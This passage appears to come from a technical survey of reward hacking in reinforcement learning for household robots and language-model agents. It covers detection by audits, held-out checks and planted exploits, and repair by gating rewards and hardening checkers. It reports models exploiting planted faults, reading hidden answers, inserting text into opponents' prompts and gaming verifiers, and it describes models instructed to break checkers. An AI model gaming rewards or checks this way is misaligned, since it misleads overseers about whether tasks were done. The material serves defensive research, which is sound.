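The raters' completion ratings for HumanoidBench were also low, averaging 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the benchmark's score. This suggests that the problem was not only an awkward gait, though there were only two raters and both knew the study's purpose. On a caregiving task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

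The correlation between people's completion ratings and benchmark scores was 0.78 on the simple arm tasks, 0.36 on the caregiving tasks and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Some of the disagreement is probably rater error, since contact force isn't visible in a video.

### Looking at behaviour as well as numbers

Statistics for each reward term can't distinguish a humanoid that pushes a package to its target from one that throws it there if both earn similar totals. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added video to the feedback used to revise rewards. GPT-5, a vision-language model, divides the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward function with a term for each. After training, it reviews video of the policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average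 score, and GPT-5 revises both the subtasks and the reward code.

In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso on the package instead of using its hands. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and added a factor to the code:

$$r_{\text{forward}} = r_{\text{raw}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

Here $r_{\text{raw}}$ is the earlier reward for moving the box forward, and $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure each hand's contact with it. If either hand lets go, the forward reward is zero. This is a sensible repair, but the reward is still a proxy, because a humanoid that rests both hands on the box while pushing with its torso could earn the same amount.

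Across four HumanoidBench tasks, agreement with the instruction was 0.47 for Eureka and 0.70 for the new system. The new system's success was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, agreement differed less, at 0.87 for Eureka and 0.95 for the new system.

Another model, GPT-4.1, produced those agreement scores by rating videos of the finished policies. The new system used similar ratings to select its rewards and Eureka did not, so some of the gain may reflect what vision-language models tend to rate highly. The improvement still seems at least partly real, because in the package example Eureka's humanoid threw the package, while the new system's humanoid pushed it.

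The results in *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) are a reason for caution about such ratings. The method uses video feedback to search a tree of past experiments, and aims to catch failures such as a four-legged robot dragging its hind legs when told to trot. A video model rated its policies 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. But people preferred its policies in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons, and the lower figure is close to chance.

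They also scored the trot from the simulator's state, combining survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness. Eureka's policy scored 79.6%, and the video model rated it 4.67. A policy from Language to Rewards, an earlier method, scored only 9.8% but got almost the same rating, 4.61. The video model's ratings alone would hardly have distinguished the two policies.

Writing one reward term per subtask also creates conflicts. In a basketball task, Lee and colleagues consistently found that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

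### Fast repairs and a proxy one level up

The best argument for automation is that reward code is easy to read and change. Li, Yang and colleagues' Minecraft agent, for example, earned a reward for moving while it searched for diamonds, and learned to pace back and forth. The language model changed the code to reward the agent only for reaching places it hadn't visited. The model later added a penalty for having lava in view, so the agent looked up or down to keep lava out of sight and could no longer explore properly. After the camera angle was limited, the agent learned to turn away from lava and keep searching.

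The weights encouraged pacing. The system fixes the size of intermediate rewards at 0.1 and the reward for success at 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earned 0.1 at every step could collect almost 10 in total, far more than the reward for finding a diamond. The language model could change only the signs of these rewards, so it fixed each exploit by adding a condition and left the imbalance in place.

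The argument against automation concerns how the loop chooses between rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the problem as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces from reward $R$, and $F$ is the score used to compare policies. Training optimises the policy for $R$, and the search optimises $R$ for $F$. This protects against many exploits of the added levels, since a reward that teaches an agent to walk in circles produces few successes and loses the comparison. But $F$ is usually a proxy too. If throwing the package counts as delivering it, the search has no reason to reject a reward that teaches throwing, and will prefer it if throwing works more often.

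Suppose one candidate reward function in eight teaches throwing, and throwing succeeds more often than pushing. A batch of eight independent candidates then has a 66% chance of including at least one that teaches throwing, and a batch of 40 has a 99.5% chance. Selecting the candidate with the highest success rate will favor throwing whenever it appears, so searching over more candidates makes this exploit more likely.

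Using a score only to choose among finished policies puts much less optimization pressure on it than training on it directly. A search compares a few dozen policies and can select an exploit only if one of them already uses it, while training can adjust a single policy toward an exploit over millions of steps.

Success in simulation also doesn't always predict success on a real robot. Li and colleagues describe a reward that Eureka found using simulation alone. The four-legged robot trained on it didn't walk at all in reality. A later system, DrEureka, prompted the language model to write rewards for safe, stable movement, and its policy walked at 1.21 metres per second even without varying the simulator's physics during training.

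Replacing the success score with a vision-language judge introduces the judge's errors. In the BIRD study, Claude Opus 5's ratings of low-scoring policies were about as close to the benchmark as people's ratings. For high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42, compared with 0.23 for people, so it was least reliable when the search had to choose between good candidates.

The compute required is a further obstacle for language-model agents. A BIRD search on HumanoidBench took about 24 hours of GPU time to train 40 small controllers. Ramrakhya and colleagues used eight GPUs and 50 million steps to train a single agent, and a search of the same size would need 40 such runs.

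## Detecting exploitation

When an agent exploits a reward, its training reward usually rises, just as it does when the agent gets better at the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues call the difference between the true objective and the proxy reward the proxy gap. Nobody can compute this gap for most tasks, because the true objective exists only as the designer's intention. Detection methods therefore compare the reward with other evidence. Most published tests of these methods used text games, reasoning puzzles and software, and some of the methods are harder to use in simulated homes.

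### Training reward against a held-out check

A held-out check is a test of success that is not part of the training reward. At regular intervals, the developer runs the agent on a fixed set of tasks, scores the results with both the reward and the held-out check, and plots both scores over time.

Logging each level of a layered reward separately also helps detect exploitation, because the total can hide a failure. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* points out that in many existing rewards, high visual or physical scores can make up for a failed task. Separate logging takes almost no extra computation, since the training program already computes every term before adding them up. In Lee and colleagues' system, the instructions for writing reward code require each component to be stored under its own name.

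The next table shows how this could happen with Chen and colleagues' robot-arm reward, which gives 3 points for success and 0.5 for each accurate description of the scene. The success rates, episode lengths and description scores are invented, and the table leaves out discounting and the rewards for approaching objects.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeed | 40% | 40% | 25% |
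| Average turns per episode | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Success reward per episode | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Description reward per episode | 1.0 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Total reward | 2.2 | 5.4 | 7.05 |

The total reward more than triples while the agent gets worse at the task. By the middle column, the separate logs already show a lower-level reward rising while task success stays flat, which is the warning pattern. The longer episodes are another clue, because finishing the task ends the episode.

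Lower-level rewards can rise while the success rate stays flat even without exploitation. With Lei and colleagues' reward, agents normally learn format first, then relevance, then the goal, so a flat success rate is expected early on. It becomes suspicious if a lower level has been near its maximum for a long time and success still hasn't risen, or if success falls. Logging each level separately can't expose an exploit of the success check itself, since every level may then rise together. Detecting that kind of exploit requires another check that uses different information.

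Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a software task whose true score they could compute exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, and a 4-billion-parameter model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so another program can work out exactly which features matter. The researchers trained the model with a weaker checker, which tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision but doesn't check whether any are unnecessary. They also scored every rollout with the exact checker.

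After 150 training steps, the weaker checker gave the model a score of 0.940 on held-out examples, but the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A model trained on the exact score reached 0.871. The first model had learned to cite far too many features, in one case eight when only three determined the result. The number of cited features rose clearly, but the explanations didn't get noticeably longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the problem.

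A household simulator can't provide an exact true score, but it can run extra checks on the simulated state. If the training reward tests only whether a chicken wing is hot, the held-out check might also test whether glasses on the counter are still upright. The extra work is mainly running more rollouts, since 100 test tasks are too few to reliably reveal a small decline.

When a learned judge scores a level, another judge can serve as the held-out check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains models to write answers that meet a list of criteria, grades an evaluation set every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. It treats a growing difference between their scores as a sign of hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three judges from different families and counts a criterion as met only if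 all three agree that it is.

The panel and the training judge use the same criteria, so comparing them can expose the judge's errors but not a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. Requiring all three judges to agree also creates a difference from the start. If each independently recognises 90% of the criteria that an answer meets, all three will agree on only about 73%. The relevant evidence is therefore growth in the difference during training.

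### Auditing passes by hand

The most direct way to find out whether passes are real is to have people examine a random sample of them. Suppose they watch 200 rollouts that the checker passed and find that 30 did not complete the task. The estimated share of false passes is 15%, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.05$$

The true share of reported successes that are false is therefore probably between about 10% and 20%. If the checker reports a 60% success rate, about 51% of all rollouts (48% to 54%) are real successes that the checker accepted. The audit can't show how many real successes the checker rejected unless people also examine a sample of reported failures.

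Halving the margin of error takes four times as many rollouts, or 800. Rare exploits are hard to find at either size. If one pass in a hundred uses a particular exploit, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing it. Training can quickly make a rare exploit common, so it makes sense to repeat the audit on recent rollouts. With 200 rollouts per audit, a rise in false passes from 15% to 25% would be clear, but a rise to 20% could easily be chance.

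Auditors also disagree with one another. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), experts labelled 2,156 episodes from a range of reinforcement-learning environments. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If half the episodes had involved hacking, the experts would have agreed on about 92% of the labels. Auditors of simulated robots need the simulator's records as well as the video, because some faults, such as the excessive contact forces in the BIRD study, aren't visible.

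Language models can read far more rollouts than people can. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples of text and software tasks, some with reward hacking and some without. The best model gave a hacked example a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 96% of the time. But the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which agents used tools over many turns, and the share of hacks they caught there was 25 to 28 points lower.

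Those two datasets also differ from the others in length and labelling, so the number of turns may not be the cause. The result is still discouraging for household tasks, which also take many turns. A transcript may also omit the decisive fact. "Put the wing in the microwave" reads the same whether or not the wing ended up inside, so a model that audits household rollouts needs the final state too. It is reasonable to have the model flag suspicious rollouts and have people examine those plus a random sample. People need the random sample to estimate how common false passes are, which they can't do from the flagged rollouts alone.

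### Testing the checker on known cases

A developer can also test a checker before training by giving it cases whose correct verdict is already known. Froger and colleagues did this for the verifier in Gaia2, their simulated smartphone. Each task comes with a reference solution, the shortest list of state-changing actions that completes it. They altered these solutions in ways that either should or should not change the verdict, and compared the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones. Under Gaia2's rules, for example, a solution with two independent actions swapped should still pass, while one that replies to the wrong email should fail.

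The same method would work for heating the chicken wing. Starting from a plan that completes the task, a developer could make these changes:

| Change to the correct plan | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Open the microwave before fetching the wing | Pass |
| Open and close an unrelated drawer on the way | Pass |
| Leave out switching on the microwave | Fail |
| Put the wing on top of the microwave | Fail |
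| Heat a different piece of food | Fail |

At EmboMatrix's average of 0.07 seconds per rollout, testing a thousand altered plans would take just over a minute, so a developer could rerun these tests after every change to the checker. But Froger and colleagues acknowledge that the tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and that the altered solutions may not resemble what real agents do. For example, a developer would probably not have thought to include the code-like messages that the first version of their verifier wrongly accepted.

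They therefore also compared the verifier with people's labels on 450 real attempts by various models. Of the attempts it passed, 99% were correct, and it passed 95% of the correct ones. When a language model judged whole attempts by itself, only 53% of the attempts it passed were correct. The 99% figure applies to ordinary attempts, though, and an agent trained against the verifier might find errors in it that these models never came across.

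Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether a checker ranks attempts correctly, which matters more for training than the exact scores. They generated explanations of known quality for 60 situations and measured how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The checker that ignored unnecessary features had an error rate of 21%. A checker that tested only whether the decision was right had an error rate of 50%, the same as guessing at random.

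This test predicted the kind of problem each checker caused, but not its severity. Arunkumar and colleagues trained with the first checker in ten more runs, varying the model and the training settings. The true score was lower in all ten than with training on the exact score, and clearly lower in seven. The size of the drop varied, and they couldn't explain why.

Ranking tests are easy to set up for household and robot-arm rewards. A developer could use one to discover, without any training, that Chen and colleagues' arm reward gives a higher score to an agent that stalls and describes the scene than to one that finishes early.

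### Planting exploits

Audits and held-out checks have to infer that an exploit took place. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this by planting exploits and recording when an agent uses one. They put a program called a wrapper between the agent and an existing game. It passes on the agent's moves and adds a small simulated file system that the agent can explore.

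The files contain four kinds of exploit. In single-player games, the agent may find the hidden answer or a fault in the code that enforces the rules. In two-player games, it may find its opponent's private instructions or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads. The wrapper detects the use of these exploits by applying a fixed rule to every action, without a judge.

The researchers tested 12 models on 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. Each model played each game in five runs of three games, and a run counted as hacked if the model used a planted exploit at least once. The table shows the percentage of hacked runs for five of the models and the average for all 12.

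| Model | Hidden answer | Fault in the rules | Reading opponent's instructions | Inserting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |
| All 12 models | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |

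A model's rate for one kind of exploit is a poor predictor of its rate for another. Small differences in rates are also unreliable, because only five games have a planted fault in the rules. The 28% and 36% in that column, for example, differ by about two runs. Newer models may behave differently.

In further tests with five models, harder games generally led to more hacking. Telling the models not to exploit anything reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had used the hidden answer once almost always used it again.

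A low exploitation rate may only mean that a model didn't find the exploit. In a Wordle test, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the hidden answer every time the prompt told them where it was, but never when they had to look for it. A high rate is also ambiguous, because the main prompts didn't forbid opening other files and a model may open one out of curiosity. In some runs, however, the models wrote that they had found a bug and would use it to win, which is hard to explain as an accident.

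To adapt this method to a simulated home, a developer could add a faulty appliance to a few test rooms, such as a microwave that marks food as hot when someone presses an unrelated button. No legitimate attempt at the task should require pressing that button, or the log will fill up with false alarms. Roth and colleagues note that their method assumes the environment has no other faults, and physics simulators rarely meet that condition. The developer should also keep these rooms out of training, because the agent would learn to use the fault if doing so earned a reward.

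### Rechecking under changed conditions

A correct solution should usually remain correct when details that don't matter to the task change. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) applies this idea to a reasoning task. A model receives descriptions of several trains, is told which ones go east, and has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary checker tests whether the rule labels every train in the example correctly, so a model can pass without finding any pattern, by listing the eastbound trains by name.

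The researchers then renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave four shortcut answers and the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. (The paper's text gives 84 for high effort, but the counts in its table add up to 83.) More reasoning also raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 mini solved properly, from about 55% to 80%. Most shortcuts came on the harder tasks.

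Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models such as GPT-4o that, as far as they know, had not learned to reason through training on automatically checked answers. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Their training experiment gives stronger evidence, because it used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in which checker supplied the reward. With the ordinary checker, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250 of 500 and then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the scores stayed together throughout.

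Each training run took 64 GPUs for about two days, but the detection method takes little compute because it runs the checker twice on the same answer and needs no further output from the model. It misses any exploit that still passes after the change between the two checks. The experiments cover only one kind of reasoning task.

Rechecking is harder in a simulated home, because an agent that works in turns chooses each action in response to what it has just seen. If the developer moves the microwave, the old actions no longer work, so the agent has to attempt the task again. It may fail because the new room is harder, even if its first success was genuine. The LOOKOUT tests for ALFWorld have the same problem when they alter whole games. A developer can limit this problem by changing only details that don't affect the difficulty, such as object names, colours or the position of furniture the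 agent doesn't need.

Another option is to replay the same actions with slightly different physics. Zhou and colleagues did this by limiting how fast the engine could push objects apart. A success that depends on an error in the physics should disappear in the replay. But a robot that earns credit by stopping just above a bell would still earn it under almost any physics settings, because the fault is in the check that awards the credit.

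### When the detector becomes a reward

A developer with a working detector can use it in training by penalising whatever it flags. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a classifier that scores code for shortcuts while a model is still writing it, and that uses little enough compute to supply a penalty throughout training. But the detector then becomes another proxy reward. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up the exploit or by finding a version that the detector misses, and training reinforces both.

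There is evidence for this concern in language-model training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked as a penalty. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), however, detectors that had shaped the reward still recognised nearly all of a fixed set of hacked responses afterwards. Because those responses were collected earlier, the test doesn't show whether the detectors would catch new exploits.

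The usual reply is to keep the detector for evaluation rather than train against it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a simple example using a test for whether an AI has the intended goals. In its example, only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train against the test and misaligned models can easily learn to pass it, the chance that the resulting model is aligned stays near 10%. If they use the test only at the end and discard every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, by the same formula that gives the share of a judge's passes that are real.

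The same reasoning applies to a robot agent and a test for reward hacking. Because only 18% of models pass, developers who hold the test back have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. Holding the test back also helps much less when aligned models are rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to only about 2%.

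A response, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on the test can sometimes be better than holding it back. Training on the test may make it less informative but may also produce more good models, so the better choice depends on which effect is larger. The post also notes that training on a very similar proxy can weaken a held-out test. If a vision-language model supplies the reward for a robot's descriptions, then the same model with a different prompt is a poor held-out check.

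Even a well-separated check loses some of its value with use. A developer who tries 40 sets of reward weights and keeps the one with the best held-out score, as happens in automated reward search, has selected partly for the check's errors. One precaution is to reserve a second check or a hand audit for the final agent.

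## Reducing exploitation

Designers can change the reward formula, the information that the agent and the judge receive, the checker, or the training algorithm. Each change blocks particular exploits, but most changes slow learning or add computation.

### Limiting the lower levels

The simplest remedy is to cap the reward being exploited. Chen and colleagues' robot-arm reward can give an agent more for stalling and describing the scene than for finishing the task. If description rewards were capped at a total of 1 per episode, stalling would earn 1 and finishing would earn 4. But once an agent reached the cap, it would have no further reason to describe the scene accurately.

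Rewarding each subgoal only once stops an agent from repeating it for more reward, but the agent can still collect the reward and then undo the work. *From History to State* (2026) deals with this in ALFWorld by subtracting reward when the agent loses progress, for example by walking away from the destination before putting the object down. A language model drafts these rules, people check them, and a fixed program applies them, so the agent has no learned judge to exploit during training.

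Another option is to use only penalties at the lowest level. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) does this to protect a learned judge that checks for repeated attempts to fix and retest code. An agent could mislead the judge by running the same test several times, so a program subtracts 1 for such empty repetition. *HIPIF* (2026) similarly penalises an agent that repeats an action and gets the same observation while pursuing the same subgoal. Such rules can punish sensible repetition. When Chen and Chen made ALFWorld actions fail at random, repeating failed actions restored their Patrol script's success rate to 100%.

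Fading removes the lower reward levels once the agent no longer needs them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earned one reward for its results and another for good working habits, such as inspecting the video. When the weight on the habit reward was fixed, that reward kept rising while the result reward fell after update 30, possibly because the agent spent its limited turns on the habits. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

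Fading out extra rewards too early can be worse than not fading them at all. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025), which trains models to answer questions from retrieved documents, a linear fade lowered the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 2.35 percentage points compared with fixed weights. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead tests the model on held-out tasks at regular intervals and uses the score to switch extra rewards on or off, one at a time. Because that score influences training, the final evaluation needs different tasks.

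With GRPO, fading out a reward gradually can have the same effect as removing it suddenly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so when a group's rollouts differ only in the fading reward, that reward keeps its full influence until its weight is almost zero. Designers can avoid this by dropping the division.

Potential-based rewards don't need to be faded out during training, because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* argues that any system using a language model's feedback as reward should adopt this form or justify departing from it. That is good advice for PPO, but GRPO would learn nothing from rewards of this form. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, proves a version of this invariance result for fixed-length episodes, but its experiments set the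 potential to zero and reward only the final result.

### Paying only after success

Gating is stricter. The agent receives the lower-level rewards only if the task succeeds:

$$r = \mathbb{I}[\text{success}]\,(M + b)$$

Here $M$ is the reward for success and $b$ is the sum of the lower-level rewards. An agent earns nothing if it touches the microwave, describes the room and then stops.

But a full gate also gives no reward to an agent that puts the wing in the microwave and forgets to switch it on. The four failed rollouts that scored 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2 with the illustrative weights would all score 0 with a gate, so their advantages would also be 0. Designers added dense rewards so that agents could learn from groups like this one, where every rollout fails, and a full gate removes that benefit. An agent that sometimes succeeds can still learn from gated rewards to succeed with fewer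 wasted steps.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tried a looser gate on software repair in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. Their 3-billion-parameter agent earned up to 0.4 per turn for well-formed, successful tool calls. It also received 10 for a working repair, 0 for a repair that failed the tests, −1 for submitting no change, and −2 for never submitting. If these rewards are simply added, an agent that uses all 15 turns and never submits can earn $15 \times 0.4 - 2 = 4$, while one that submits a failed repair on turn 5 can earn only 2. The agent learned to run search commands until its turns ran out.

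With the gate, the agent received the per-turn rewards only if it submitted a code change, though the change did not have to work. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

| Training | Submitted | Changed code before submitting | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain sum, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |

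The gate prevented the collapse, but the agent didn't get better at repairing software. About 71% of its attempts ended with an empty submission, compared with 28% before training. The share rose because the penalty was 1 for an empty submission and 2 for no submission, which made an empty submission the easiest way to improve the reward.

Sun and colleagues also varied the gate. Without a gate, the submission rate fell to zero after 75 steps. Improvement was slower when the gate required a working repair than when it required only a submission, as expected from the argument about failed groups.

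A gate can also open gradually. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers, another for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. With a plain sum, the training score reached about 0.50 by step 1,000 while exact matches on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then switched to

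$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,b, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

where $F$ measures how well the answer matches the reference, from 0 to 1. The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

Verma reports that this stopped the hacking, and recommends a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. Policy-gradient training doesn't differentiate the reward, so the more likely benefit is that partly correct answers still earn some credit. Because the formula gates penalties as well as bonuses, it fails to penalize wasted searches when the answer is completely wrong. Verma also warns that on tasks where nearly every answer scores 0, the gate again leaves the agent with no reward to learn from.

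*OpenReward* (2025) gives some evidence for using a gate when an agent succeeds fairly often. It trains a judge that can search for evidence, with a gate that rewards tool use only if the final judgement is correct. The judge searched too much without the gate, and too little when trained with the outcome reward alone.

### Hiding the answer from the agent

Some exploits depend on information the agent shouldn't have. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on grid puzzles, navigation and robot-arm tasks. After each action, the model had to infer which action had caused the change, using its descriptions of the scene before and after. They call this retrospective world modelling, and it was meant to favour actions whose effects the model understood over useless ones, such as pushing a box against a wall.

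The model gives every possible action $a$ a score $v(a)$ from −5 to 5 for how well it explains the change. If the agent actually took action $a_t$, the extra reward is

$$r^{\text{retro}}_t = \frac{v(a_t) - \max_{a \ne a_t} v(a)}{10}$$

Suppose the player moved right. If the model gives "left" a score of 5 and "right" a score of −5, the reward is −1. If it gives "right" a score of 5 and the next best action a score of −1, the reward is 0.6.

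The agent's history normally includes its own past actions, so the agent can copy the answer without looking at the change. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of preventing this. The table shows success rates. The baseline is VAGEN, which only predicts forwards.

| What the model sees when inferring its action | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| VAGEN, no inference about past actions | 0.41 | 0.43 |
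| Full history | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| History with 10% of actions masked | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| History with 20% masked | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| History with 50% masked | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Only the two descriptions | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The added inference did not help when the full history was included. Masking a few actions helped, but masking half of them removed information the agent needed for planning. A separate prompt containing only the two descriptions solved both problems but required an extra model query each turn.

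The weight of the extra reward mattered as much as the prompt. In Sokoban, a weight of 0.05 brought almost no gain over VAGEN, while 0.50 cut success from 0.58 to 0.29. At the higher weight, the extra reward quickly reached its maximum because the agent learned to take actions it could explain instead of actions that solved the puzzle. The scoring rule also mattered. On FrozenLake, simply rewarding the model for naming the right action gave a success rate of only about 0.30.

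These results are inconsistent, because the best scores, 0.58 and 0.75, are also the scores for the paper's basic configuration, which its appendix lists as having no retrospective reward. So it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward and how much from asking the model to reason backwards. The separate prompt may also leave a way to cheat, since the agent writes both descriptions and could mention its action in the second.

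### Asking a judge about one well-chosen image

A learned judge makes more mistakes on some images than on others, so a designer can choose which images to show it. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLMeg, a system that queries a vision-language model at most once per episode. The trained policy is a small robot controller, not a language model.

Before training, the designer collects three to five expert videos of the task and uses them to fine-tune a video generator. At the start of each episode, the generator uses the first camera image to produce a video of a successful attempt. A small network then compares each of the robot's camera images with the last part of that video. If no image is similar enough, the success reward is 0 and the judge, GPT-5.5, isn't called. Otherwise, the program sends the most similar image to GPT-5.5 with the starting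 image and a finished example, and GPT-5.5 outputs 1 or 0.

This filter helps most early in training, when true successes are rare. With one success in a hundred rollouts, only 3% of the rollouts passed by the earlier 77%-accurate judge were true successes. A filter that removed nine tenths of the failures and none of the successes would raise that share to about 25% with the same judge.

Liu and colleagues tested the judge on images of a robot closing a tap. When the arm's position resembled the expert's, the judge was right 100% of the time with the reference images and 42% of the time without them. When the arm was elsewhere, the judge recognised only 20% of successes and 80% of failures, which is on average no better than guessing. Each percentage comes from only 10 or 20 images, so the exact values mean little, but the gaps are large.

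Rewards for success alone were too rare to train on, so VLMeg adds a dense reward for following the generated video. The robot receives part of this reward only when it gets further along the video than before, so it cannot collect that part repeatedly for the same progress. Without the judge, the dense reward can favour an arm that copies the expert's movements but never moves the object. Skipping the filter and asking the judge about the last image of every episode used more queries and gave less accurate verdicts.

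VLMeg's performance depended on the balance between its success reward and its dense reward. With a weight of 1 on success, the dense reward dominated and the robot learned poorly on one of two tasks. A weight of 50 worked well on that task but was unstable on the other, so VLMeg used 10. It did better than five other learned rewards on all 12 simulated tasks. Training took 6.6 hours, including 3.1 hours generating videos, compared with 5.2 and 5.5 hours for two of the alternatives.

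When the program chooses the best image, a robot that closes a drawer and then reopens it could still pass, because the chosen image may show the drawer shut.

### Repairing the checker

Changing the weights or what the judge sees won't fix a faulty checker. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used language models to find and repair faults in checkers for software tasks. They used weaker models for the repairs than for later testing the repaired checkers, because developers need checkers that will withstand future agents.

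The process first moves the checker to a separate workspace, where the agent can't edit it, and copies across only the files the agent was supposed to produce. One model, the hacker, then reads the checker's code and tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, another model, the fixer, proposes a repair. The repair has to pass a review, accept a collection of known correct solutions, and let a fresh model solve the task honestly. The hacker then attacks the repaired checker, for up to 15 rounds.

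GPT-5.6 Luna did this for 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded when told to look for exploits.

| Test with Claude Opus 5 | Original checker | Separate workspace | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits found without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Exploits with hints about known attacks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
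| Exploits after reading the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The exploitation rate also fell for the other two test models when they had no help, from 43.5% to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 23.2% to 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were instructed to cheat, so these rates don't indicate how often agents would cheat without being told to.

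Repeated search was worth the extra computation. Collecting up to 15 successful attacks first and then making a single repair left Opus 5 with a 72.5% attack success rate when it could read the code, and fewer honest solutions passed. Repeated search without tests on each repair reduced exploitation slightly more than with them, to 57.5%, but the honest pass rate dropped to 71.2%, which made the checker less useful as a reward.

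All these tests were on software, and Zeng and colleagues leave training an agent with the repaired checkers to future work. The large gain from separate workspaces may not carry over to a simulated home, where the agent usually can't edit the checker anyway. The repair loop might carry over, since a hacker could read the goal predicates and look for action lists that satisfy them without heating the wing. The remaining 63.1% is a reason for caution, because an agent in training makes many attempts and can find by trial and error the exploits another model finds by reading the code.

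### Limiting drift and retraining judges

GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model is supposed to keep the agent from straying into strange behaviour. In the usual formulation, training maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that does this best gives a rollout $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

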